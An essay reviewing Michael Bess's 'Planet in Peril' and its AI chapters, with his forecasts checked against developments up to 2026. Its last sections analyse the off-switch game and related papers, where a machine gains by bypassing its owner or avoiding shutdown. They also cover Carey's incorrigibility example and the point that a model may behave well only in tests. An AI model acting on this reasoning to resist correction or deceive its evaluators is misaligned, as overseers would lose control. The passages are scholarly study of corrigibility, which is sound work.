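# Michael Bess's "Planet in Peril" (2022) and its account of artificial intelligence

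## The book, its author and its argument about four dangers

*Planet in Peril* is a book by the historian Michael Bess about climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Cambridge University Press published it in October 2022 with the subtitle *Humanity's Four Greatest Challenges and How We Can Overcome Them*. Bess calls each of the four a mega-danger, a threat that could kill a large part of humankind and that no country can manage alone. His remedy is mainly political. He wants states to build up global institutions over the next century and more, chiefly a reformed United Nations, until those institutions are strong enough to contain the dangers.

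The publisher has put the full introduction online. The account below of the other chapters is based on the publisher's summaries, Bess's overview and a review.

### The author and the contents

Bess has taught at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee since 1989. He specialises in twentieth- and twenty-first-century Europe, particularly in how societies and their technologies shape each other. Two of his earlier books touch on dangers he takes up again here: a 1993 study of four intellectuals who worked for peace in the nuclear age, among them the physicist Leo Szilard, and a prize-winning history of environmentalism in France. In *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2015), he looked at drugs, implants and genetic changes that might raise human abilities far above their present level, and treated AI as one of several "wild cards". His university profile, Vanderbilt University's *Michael Bess*, lists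 AI and superintelligence among his research keywords. Superintelligence is the usual word for a machine far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Bess is not a computer scientist, and he turns to people who are, above all Stuart Russell, for ways to control AI.

The book has 22 chapters in five parts. Part I describes each danger in its own chapter. Part II covers the solutions on offer and ends with a chapter on international rivalry, where, according to its title, "every solution stumbles". The remaining parts move forward in time, from steps that governments could take now, through new international bodies for the late twenty-first century, to a world government in about 2150. Bess also includes eleven fictional vignettes set in the future. *Scared Yet?*, Michael Ray Taylor's review in the Tennessee humanities publication *Chapter 16*, describes two of them. In the first,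 set in 2029, two high-school students accidentally release a home-made virus that kills half the world. The second, more than a hundred pages later, retells the story in 2054, with international safeguards that prevent the disaster.

AI gets a fairly small share of the book, too little for a detailed technical case. Chapter 5, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers the technology's rewards and risks (pages 57 to 76), and chapter 8 covers the problem of controlling it (pages 106 to 114). Together these take up 29 of some 328 pages of main text, or about 9 per cent. Part of chapter 10, *Do It Now* (2022), proposes preparing for mass unemployment, and part of chapter 11, *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years* (2022), proposes a treaty on AI and cyberwarfare. The ten chapters between page 168 and the conclusion, nearly half the main text, concern politics and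 institutions for all four dangers together.

Chapter 8, *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (2022), introduces most of the AI vocabulary. Bess separates narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task, such as playing the board game Go, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people can. He expects an AGI to be an agent, something that pursues goals by its own decisions and can plan, learn and adapt, and he thinks agents are much harder to control than things. The task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want and value is generally called alignment. He favours Russell's solution, "humble AI", a machine that serves human preferences and is never certain what they are.

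### Why these four

In *Introduction*, Bess (2022) links the four dangers through a set of powerful technologies: fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology (the design of new living organisms) and AI. The book covers natural pandemics as well as engineered ones. People want each technology because it can do great good, but it can also do great harm. Each is hard to control, because engineers cannot easily guarantee that it will work as intended, and governments have even more trouble steering the commercial and military contests in which people develop it.

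Bess adds that all four dangers can grow exponentially, with each round of growth enlarging the base for the next, and that this growth can escape control. A thermostat runs by itself but doesn't multiply, and bacteria in a dish multiply only while someone feeds them. The influenza virus of 1918–20 multiplied and spread without anyone's direction, killing 50 million people.

Nuclear fission fits this description exactly. One atom splits and can split two more, those can split four, and after forty doublings the count passes a trillion, all in microseconds. Engineered microbes would copy themselves much as natural ones do. Bess concedes that fossil fuels do not multiply. Their use grew steeply because coal encouraged people to invent new machines, which needed more fuel. World energy use grew as much between 2000 and 2010 as it had between 1910 and 1960.

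For AI, the mechanism would be a cycle in which a machine improves itself and uses the gain to improve itself further. Bess's real example is a Google program that masters one unfamiliar game after another by trial and error. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a program that gets better at Go by playing Go has not redesigned how it learns. Bess gets from there to a runaway process by imagining an all-purpose robot that can rewrite its own software and rebuild its own body, and whose designers made self-improvement one of its aims. Someone may build such a robot, but the "common feature" of the four technologies then covers a physical reaction, a biological process, a stretch of economic history and a conjecture, and the first two are not evidence for the last.

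The argument from competition is stronger. States and companies race for these technologies because the technologies confer power, and each reasons that if it holds back, someone else will get there first. Bess traces the race among states to the international "self-help system", in which each state must provide for its own security because no authority stands above states. In *Artificial Intelligence* he expects the logic of arms races to push nations and corporations to build stronger machines as fast as they can, with safety a secondary concern. The argument would hold even if AI never improved itself and was merely very good at cyberwarfare. Bess describes a war that is over in minutes because one country's systems have taken control of another's military and civilian infrastructure.

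He also thinks AI will be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Bombs require rare materials and large industrial plants, and they leave a radioactive trace. Once scientists have worked out how to make advanced AI and synthetic biology, many laboratories could produce them and hide them more easily.

Bess leaves several well-known threats off his list because he wants dangers that could plausibly kill a great many people within the next hundred years and that people can reduce. Asteroids meet neither criterion, because impacts like the one that struck the Yucatan Peninsula 66 million years ago happen on a timescale of millions of years, and he doubts that anyone could stop one. He also excludes supervolcanoes. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago seems to have cooled the whole planet by several degrees for a few years, but scientists can hardly predict such an event, let alone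 prevent it. He omits particle colliders because teams of physicists ruled out the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider in Europe would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, is a difficult case for Bess's list. In the early 2000s, some scientists feared a "gray goo" of tiny machines that would turn all the matter on the planet into copies of themselves. Bess leaves it out because experts judged it vanishingly improbable or impossible. But gray goo, like the AI danger, involved a runaway process in machines that nobody had built, so the two differ mainly in what experts think of them. Bess claims a "clear consensus" that people need to take his four dangers seriously, though a few pages earlier he describes the experts as ranging from relaxed to alarmed. Both statements can be true if the consensus is only that nobody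 has ruled the danger out, as physicists did for the collider. That seems a good enough reason to keep AI on the list, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

### Five levels of harm and a wager

Bess sorts the possible damage into five levels:

1. Local disaster: the destruction of a city and the land around it.
2. Cataclysm: the destruction of large parts of a continent.
3. Return to the Stone Age: severe degradation of all human life.
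4. Human extinction.
5. Ecocide: the destruction of all life on the planet.

Bess thinks AI and synthetic biology would probably do no worse than level 4, while nuclear war or severe climate change could leave the planet uninhabitable for most forms of life. He does not explain why AI would stop at level 4. That level is clearly an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects, and level 3 would be one too if people never recovered. Because the scale measures destruction, it has no level for a future in which everyone survives but nobody can overrule the machines. This gap matters for AI in particular, since Bess reports that some prominent researchers worry about humans completely losing control of self-changing machines. He wrote in 2022 that AI posed no existential danger yet, and he put the more worrying machines three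 to five decades away.

The book opens on the eve of the first atomic test, in July 1945, when the physicist Enrico Fermi invited bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues could laugh, some of them nervously, because they had already examined the question. Hans Bethe had found such a reaction extremely unlikely three years earlier, and Emil Konopinski's more detailed calculations settled the matter. The episode raises the question of how much risk is tolerable when the possible loss is so large.

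Bess then offers a wager of his own, in which you gain a million dollars if you win, and you and your family die if you lose. He writes that you might accept if the chance of losing were one in a trillion, but most people would decline at one in 20, odds he likens to Russian roulette. He applies the same reasoning to humankind, arguing that common sense calls for a special kind of caution if the odds of a catastrophe from one of these technologies look closer to one in 100 than to one in a trillion.

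Bess does no arithmetic here, but a little of it makes the example clearer. Let *p* be the chance of losing and *L* the value, in dollars, that you put on the lives at stake. Judged by its average result, the deal is worth taking only if

(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 > *p* × *L*,

which means that *L* has to be smaller than $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. At one in 20 that limit is $19 million. At one in 100 it is $99 million, so anyone who values the whole family at more than that should refuse. At one in a trillion the limit is about a billion billion dollars, and accepting no longer looks mad. The tolerable chance of disaster therefore shrinks roughly in proportion as the loss grows. Someone who thinks that no sum could ever make up for the deaths would have to refuse at any odds at all. Bess evidently does not go that far, since he allows that a person might accept at one in a trillion.

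Applying the example to AI raises the stakes from a family of four to eight billion people. If the prize stayed the same, the tolerable odds would be about two billion times smaller. But advanced AI might also benefit billions of people, and the example doesn't show how to weigh that gain against extinction. The real situation is also worse in one respect, because the family can stay safe by refusing. A company that declines to build a dangerous AI is still exposed to the one its competitor builds, and so is everyone else, including people who stood to gain nothing.

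The wager also does not establish the actual odds of catastrophe. Bess says that no one can know them with any precision, and his figure of one in 100 is hypothetical. There is no equivalent of Konopinski's calculation for AI, but there are surveys. According to Obsolete, an online publication about AI, the median respondent in a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe. That is one in 20, the point at which Bess expects most people to walk away. This coincidence should carry little weight, since the researchers were giving opinions about machines that did not exist. Still, if informed opinion is even roughly right, AI falls well inside the range where Bess asks for caution.

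### What a historian adds

Much of the introduction's last third concerns what a historian can usefully say about such things. Bess argues there against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who was a director of engineering at Google. In the passage Bess quotes, Kurzweil predicts that microscopic robots will end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, but that self-copying robots of the same kind will then pose a greater threat. Strong AI will deal with those, he says, but "unfriendly" AI will be a more serious risk still. Kurzweil advises keeping defensive technologies at least a step ahead. Bess compares this cycle to a treadmill and objects to the assumption that nobody can get off.

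Historians call that assumption technological determinism, the belief that inventions arrive whatever people choose. Bess considers it a fallacy. He follows the historian David Nye, who sees a technology as an "expression of a social world" in which someone makes it, someone owns it, and some people oppose it. In his overview of *Planet in Peril* (2022), Bess argues that the future as a whole also depends on "choices, not fixed or preordained pathways". He therefore spends many pages on politics, since in his view a technical safeguard for AI will work only if governments and companies have reason to adopt it.

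His main example is the aeroplane. Orville Wright's first flight lasted twelve seconds, at 6.8 miles per hour. About four decades later a German jet fighter was flying at more than 540 miles per hour. Some science-fiction writers of the 1950s expected this trend to continue and predicted that by 2000 hypersonic craft would carry passengers between continents as easily as a city bus. Engineers built supersonic airliners, including the Concorde, but these cost airlines far too much to run, and environmental concerns were growing. The industry chose large, efficient planes that offer cheap seats and fly no faster than the airliners of the 1960s.

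Law also played a part. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, after opinion surveys in which people complained about the noise. On 30 June 2026 it proposed to replace the ban with a noise standard, as Maharishi reported in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) and Revell in *'Lightning speed'* (2026). The ban partly supports Bess's argument, because a deliberate public decision, and not only the price of fuel, kept feasible aircraft out of American skies for half a century. But the proposal to replace it shows that a later government can undo such a decision.

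The Concorde example works against strict determinism, the view that every feasible technology must spread, because supersonic airliners were feasible and did not spread. It is less clear that the example tells us much about AI. An airline that turned down the Concorde saved money and lost little to its rivals, but a company that turns down a more capable AI may lose its customers, and a government that does so may fear for its security. Air forces, for which speed could decide a fight, are a closer parallel, and they have flown supersonic fighters since the 1950s. Kurzweil could drop the claim that all feasible inventions arrive and still argue, consistently with the Concorde example, that inventions arrive when everyone who holds back expects to lose by it.

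Bess's own account of arms races comes close to the narrower claim. He writes that it will be "well-nigh impossible" to keep AI reliably aligned with human interests without fundamental changes in the political, economic and military competition around it. His hope for AI therefore depends more on states agreeing to change how they compete than on people turning down a tempting machine, as the airlines did.

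## The book's forecasts about AI, checked against events since 2022

Bess allows states most of a century to change how they compete. Whether they have that long depends on how fast AI improves, so a large part of his argument relies on only a few pages of forecasts. He published them in October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years is a short time to test predictions that run to 2072, but AI has changed a great deal in that time.

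### Seven trends and two dates

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bess names seven trends that he thinks likely over the coming decades:

1. Machines become steadily more versatile.
2. Designers build them to improve their own software and hardware as they interact with their surroundings.
3. The line between AI and robots blurs, and machines spread through society at every level.
4. People entrust machines with complex practical tasks, which require common-sense knowledge of human social life.
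5. Networks link the machines and multiply their powers.
6. Machines have to be able to refuse certain human commands, which raises the question of who controls them.
7. Arms races push nations and companies to build stronger machines as quickly as possible, with caution and safety a secondary concern.

None of these forecasts has a number or a deadline, but Bess does give dates in the introduction. He thinks that for the next decade or two, until between 2032 and 2042, the worst AI will probably do is take away jobs, including those of truck drivers, accountants, data analysts and office workers. He thinks society has a fair chance of managing the upheaval if governments pay for large retraining programmes and safety nets.

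Bess puts the greater danger three to five decades out, roughly 2052 to 2072. By then he expects general-purpose machines with human-like agency, meaning they make decisions, plan, forecast, learn, adapt, cooperate and compete with one another, and modify themselves. He doesn't explain how he arrived at either date.

### The self-improvement cycle and Chollet's objection

In Bess's account, superhuman AI would come from the second trend. He imagines an all-purpose robot that would drive your car, trade stocks, diagnose your illness and cook dinner. It would also rebuild itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He asks what would stop this cycle from repeating until the machine is "unrecognizably different from its earlier designs".

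The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the passage.

Bess illustrates his game-playing example with part of the tree of possible Go moves that Google's AlphaGo Zero searched. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. It played against itself and looked ahead through the tree, which gave it better moves than its neural network would have picked without looking ahead. It then adjusted the network to favour those moves and began again as a slightly stronger player. The cycle did improve its play, but the procedure stayed the same from the first game to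 the last. Even AlphaZero, the successor that also played chess and shogi, learned each game from scratch.

Whether a cycle runs away depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose the first round raises a machine's ability by *g*, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. The total gain is

*g* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …).

Bess's runaway robot scenario requires *r* to be at least 1, so that the total grows without limit. If *r* is one half, the total never passes 2*g*, however long the machine keeps going.

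The book's bibliography lists works on both sides of the debate over an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes the possibility very seriously. A 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, argues against it.

Chollet observes that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). In a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet explains this by arguing that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He argues that the environment is currently what limits us. If he is right, *r* should be small, because a more intelligent machine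 would soon be limited by the need for experiments, equipment and other people's work.

The observation about single brains is true, but it isn't enough to establish Chollet's conclusion, because a machine need not work alone. An AI company already has much of what a lone brain lacks, including computers, libraries, human researchers and now many AI agents. The argument about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss because it applies to a company as well as to a robot.

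Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for AI that works on its own files and also for AI that helps build a new system, even when people still do almost all the work. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the process inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

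That counts against Chollet, though not decisively. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, progress would be fast, but an explosion would require the pace to keep rising with each new model. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but grants that bottlenecks may appear. Outsiders also have little evidence to judge by, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

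### What the invented scenes can show

Bess uses fiction to make dangers like these easier to picture. Chapter 16 tells a virus story in two versions. In the 2029 version, two friends who hope to get into Stanford buy standard equipment and pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza, and build a virus in a garage. An earthquake knocks their machine off a table, and the virus infects billions of people before the first symptoms appear. It kills most of its victims within five days. In the 2054 version, eight separate safeguards stop the same two students.

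The two stories explain a mechanism well. Readers can see where the first goes wrong and consider whether each safeguard would have helped. The comparison looks a little like an experiment because the people and their aims stay the same while the rules change, but Bess also decided the outcomes.

Neither scene is evidence of how likely such a disaster is. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2029 disaster requires four things: the students make a working virus, it is both contagious and deadly, an accident releases it, and the symptoms come late. If each has a one in ten chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. Adding details such as the earthquake makes the scene more vivid but less probable. But if 10,000 pairs of students tried the same thing independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. The danger depends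 on how many people try and how often each step succeeds, and neither can be estimated from a story.

The same goes for "The Eleven-Minute Cyberwar", whose title suggests that it dramatises the minutes-long war described in the introduction. Such a scene could make clear that leaders with eleven minutes to respond may have to let machines respond for them, but it would not be evidence that real defences would fall that quickly, or at all. Bess calls the vignettes "speculative exercises" and "educated guesses", which seems about right.

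### The trends have mostly held up

The best-known measure of versatile AI is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

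Progress is less clear where nobody can check the answer automatically. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct results, which suits mathematics and code but is harder to do where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, documents a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR tried some tasks of that kind. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

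Bess was right that machines would become more versatile and that people would entrust them with complex work. METR found weaknesses in models' judgement, but these are little evidence of whether models have the common-sense social knowledge he expected. METR also rates models individually, so its results do not show how much a network of them adds. Its tasks are mostly in software and do not test whether AI is merging with robots.

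AI is now helping to improve AI, but in a way Bess did not emphasise. His robot rewrites itself, whereas people at Anthropic and OpenAI use today's models to help build the next ones. Their involvement should make the process easier to interrupt, provided the company wants to. Machines already refuse some orders, as when chatbots decline requests for help with weapons. Companies write the rules for those refusals, so for now Bess's question about who controls the machines is largely a question about companies.

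The METR assessment is also relevant to arms races. Anthropic said it made redactions to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Letting outside evaluators in suggests that the company had some interest in safety, but competition then limited what the evaluators could tell everyone else. This is close to what Bess predicted, though a developer might also withhold such information because it thinks the race is too fast.

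Bess's forecasts have been modestly successful. Where there is evidence, the trends have moved in the direction he predicted, but several were already under way when he wrote, and his forecast that machines would become "more versatile" was almost certain to come true.

### The dates look too late

Much of what Bess forecast for 2052 to 2072 exists in some form in 2026. AI agents plan, make decisions, adapt when something fails and finish software tasks that would take a person hours, though they do all this unreliably. Bess was thinking of machines with a broad range of physical as well as mental abilities, and few of these agents have bodies. Still, it is hard to see why the mental abilities should take another 26 years.

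METR estimated that the best model of early 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year and said this suggested a median of about three years until AGI, though it also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

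Bess's own history of the aeroplane gives a reason to be wary of this sort of calculation, since speeds rose steeply for forty years and then airlines stopped paying for more. The time horizon is also a narrow measure to extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often post the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the tasks behind it are software engineering. A model could have a time horizon above 2,000 hours on checkable tasks and still design tests of AI that METR's staff would find useless.

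Even specialists struggle to forecast AI progress over much shorter periods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered her software forecasts "much too conservative" because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from a previous best of about five (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. Her January forecast had also been wide, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

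Errors like these within a single year are good reason to distrust any confident date for AGI, early or late. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, more than about the machines. That may be true of the long-range claims, but measurements can now help decide between 2030 and 2052, and so far they favour the earlier date. Bess's range could be right only if progress slowed sharply, or if "human-like" meant having a body as capable as ours.

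It's too early to judge the forecast about jobs, which has at least six years left to run. Studies of programmers show why large gains on tasks need not quickly lead to job losses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Neither result shows how many programmers firms will employ, but the second suggests that a firm can't simply dismiss half its staff when each of them writes twice as much code.

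Even so, Bess's order of events looks doubtful. He expected unemployment to be the main worry for a decade or two before capable agents arrived, but they arrived within four years.

This is a problem for his political proposals, because the stronger United Nations he describes belongs to about 2100. On his own dates, the dangerous machines arrive 28 to 48 years before it. If they arrive around 2030, the gap is about 70 years. His slow path to global government might still help manage AI over the long run, but only the measures he proposes for the next few years, such as a treaty on AI and cyberwarfare, would come in time to prepare the world for the first such machines.

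### What Bess has said since

Bess does not appear to have revised his dates. On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, his university posted a video, *Intersections artificial intelligence society with Michael Bess*, with a description that mentions an AI race that "outpaces regulation". He discussed the book on the New Books Network and with Andrew Keen in Lit Hub's *Climate, Pandemic, Artificial Intelligence, and Nukes*. In July 2023 he was a guest on Emma Chamberlain's podcast, in the episode *what history can teach us, a talk with michael bess*. According to Chamberlain's description, they talked about how technology has affected the quality of life over the past few centuries. The published descriptions of these conversations mention no new forecast for AI.

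His website has none either. It lists three books in progress, on world poverty, human flourishing and human nature. The last, *What Makes Us Human?*, is meant to examine the boundaries between animals, people and "advanced informatic machines".

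## Why machines that act as agents are hard to control, and Stuart Russell's design

In *Planet in Peril*, Bess bases his argument about control on the boundaries between animals, people and machines. He writes that people have faced two kinds of control problem for thousands of years. They have become very good at controlling the objects and animals around them, but they have never become good at controlling one another, because people are agents who talk back, deceive, adapt and outwit whoever is in charge. Advanced AI would move machines from the first group to the second.

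The atomic test of 1945 shows what it is like to control an object, even a deadly one. Four people had kill switches. Donald Hornig, a 25-year-old chemist, kept his hand on the last one, ready to stop the countdown if a needle flickered. The bomb might have failed, but it could not have noticed Hornig or acted to stop him, as a machine that makes plans might.

Bess supports this with a 2014 warning that he credits to the physicist Stephen Hawking and to Russell. It comes from an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, in which Hawking, Russell and colleagues imagined AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers" and developing weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. Bess calls Hawking a Nobel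 laureate, but the laureate among the four authors was Frank Wilczek. Three of the four were physicists, so the warning relies mostly on Russell for expertise in AI. The article describes what "one can imagine" and does not estimate how likely any of it is.

### What the comparison leaves out

Bess separates the two groups too sharply. A wolf pursues goals, learns and adapts, so it is an agent in much the same sense, yet people control wolves fairly well because people can outthink them. Other people are harder to control mainly because they are about as clever as whoever is trying to control them. The argument is therefore weaker for agents less clever than people and stronger for a superintelligence, which might outthink its owners as easily as farmers outthink cattle.

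Designers also have powers over a machine that nobody has over a person. They choose what it learns from. They can copy it, put the copies through thousands of tests, and return to an earlier version if the new one misbehaves. They can also look inside it while it works. An employer with similar powers over job applicants would hire very few dishonest people.

Still, these powers have limits. The behaviour of a modern AI system comes from billions of numbers set during training, and researchers can interpret only some of them. A machine that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Copying a machine also copies its flaws, whereas a firm's employees have different faults. The designers keep these advantages only while they can stop the machine and change it.

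### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell blames the danger on the usual way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People rarely write down everything they care about. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, compares this to the genie who grants three wishes, where the third is always to undo the first two. A capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to block the third wish, since it cannot achieve anything once someone has switched it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the machine would have this reason even without a survival instinct.

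Humble AI, a design Bess takes from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), would be uncertain about human preferences and learn about them by observing what people do. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwelcome. A machine designed only to satisfy human preferences therefore has a reason to let people switch it off. According to the summary of chapter 8, Bess thinks this uncertainty "restores ultimate control" to the people in charge.

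### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and one colleague, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. A machine is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

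A person who always judges correctly allows the action only if *U* is not negative. Waiting therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so on average it is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Here is an illustration, which is not in Bess. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The three options are then worth, on average:

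- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- switching off: 0
- waiting for a person who always judges rightly: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Even if the machine calculates a 90 per cent chance that the action is good, it does better to wait for the person, who will catch the one bad case in ten.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Waiting is then worth

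0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*,

which drops below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. Beyond that point the machine does better to ignore the person. A more confident machine tolerates even less error. If the chance of harm were one in 100 instead of one in ten, the limit would be about 2 per cent. If the machine were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain nothing, and any chance of human error would make it a loss.

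Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give an example where it is sensible: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a superintelligence might rate every adult as error-prone as the toddler. They also found that making the machine less sure of itself strengthens its incentive to accept correction but, past a certain point, makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

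Even a very small chance of error can make it better for a machine not to ask its owner. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes an assistant that is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. By its estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is reliable. Once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking. This can happen even if the owner isn't foolish, because the assistant might mishear the answer or suspect that the owner is lying or self-deceived. Neth also points out that a machine can value information without deferring, since it can listen to a "no" and then go ahead.

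Even a person who never makes a mistake may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell again among the authors, looked at what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the machine knows which of the two its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

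| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75, so she is better off with a machine that sometimes bypasses her. The machine is working as designed, because its aim was always to serve her interests, and obeying her was only a means to that. The conflict would disappear if the machine could tell her everything it had seen, but that becomes less realistic as machines come to know far more than their users. Simple remedies can also backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information made the machine defer less.

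### When the machine is wrong about people

In these examples, the machine starts with a reasonable idea of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when it doesn't. A corrigible machine is one that accepts correction, and CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind Russell's design.

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. There is also a one in ten chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus belongs, so that the machine counts the −50 as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it scores both possible outcomes higher than the safe action. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The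 highest possible result is 2, so the person would do better not to play.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the machine has no uncertainty for a shutdown command to resolve. Carey then considered a machine hard-wired to obey that command regardless of its own calculations. This made the game worth playing again, with an average value of 0.9, but only until the machine had a way to avoid the point where the switch worked. A large reward for shutting down was no better, since it led even a correctly programmed machine to shut down. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that still works when the rest of the program is wrong, and that the machine has no incentive to remove. Carey thought such a system was feasible within Russell's framework.

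Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's work, makes a broader objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which appeared ten days before Bess's book, sets out the argument along with Russell's replies. A machine that defers because it still has something to learn can instead avoid shutdown, learn all it can about human preferences, and then act on its conclusions. If those conclusions are wrong, people will object, but the machine will already have taken their objections into account. The machine can reach this point while still uncertain, if it expects too little benefit from further evidence to justify collecting it.

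Russell replied that a machine could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. As long as it has more to learn, it will act cautiously and ask permission. If it ended up slightly wrong about what people want but still gave them 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without it. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to write a learning rule that would come that close.

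The disagreement is largely about whether a machine could form a mistaken picture of human preferences that no later evidence would correct. Carey's sign error shows that this is possible in principle, though not how likely it is in a carefully built system. A smaller problem arises even without programming errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can infer from watching someone who simply pursues a goal. For example, suppose a person who wants only tea always fills the kettle, while a person who would be equally happy with coffee fills it half the time. If a machine starts out considering the two equally likely and sees someone fill the kettle, it should assign a probability of only two-thirds to that person wanting only tea. Russell's framework allows people to reduce this problem by choosing actions that teach the machine what they want.

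### How developers train today's models

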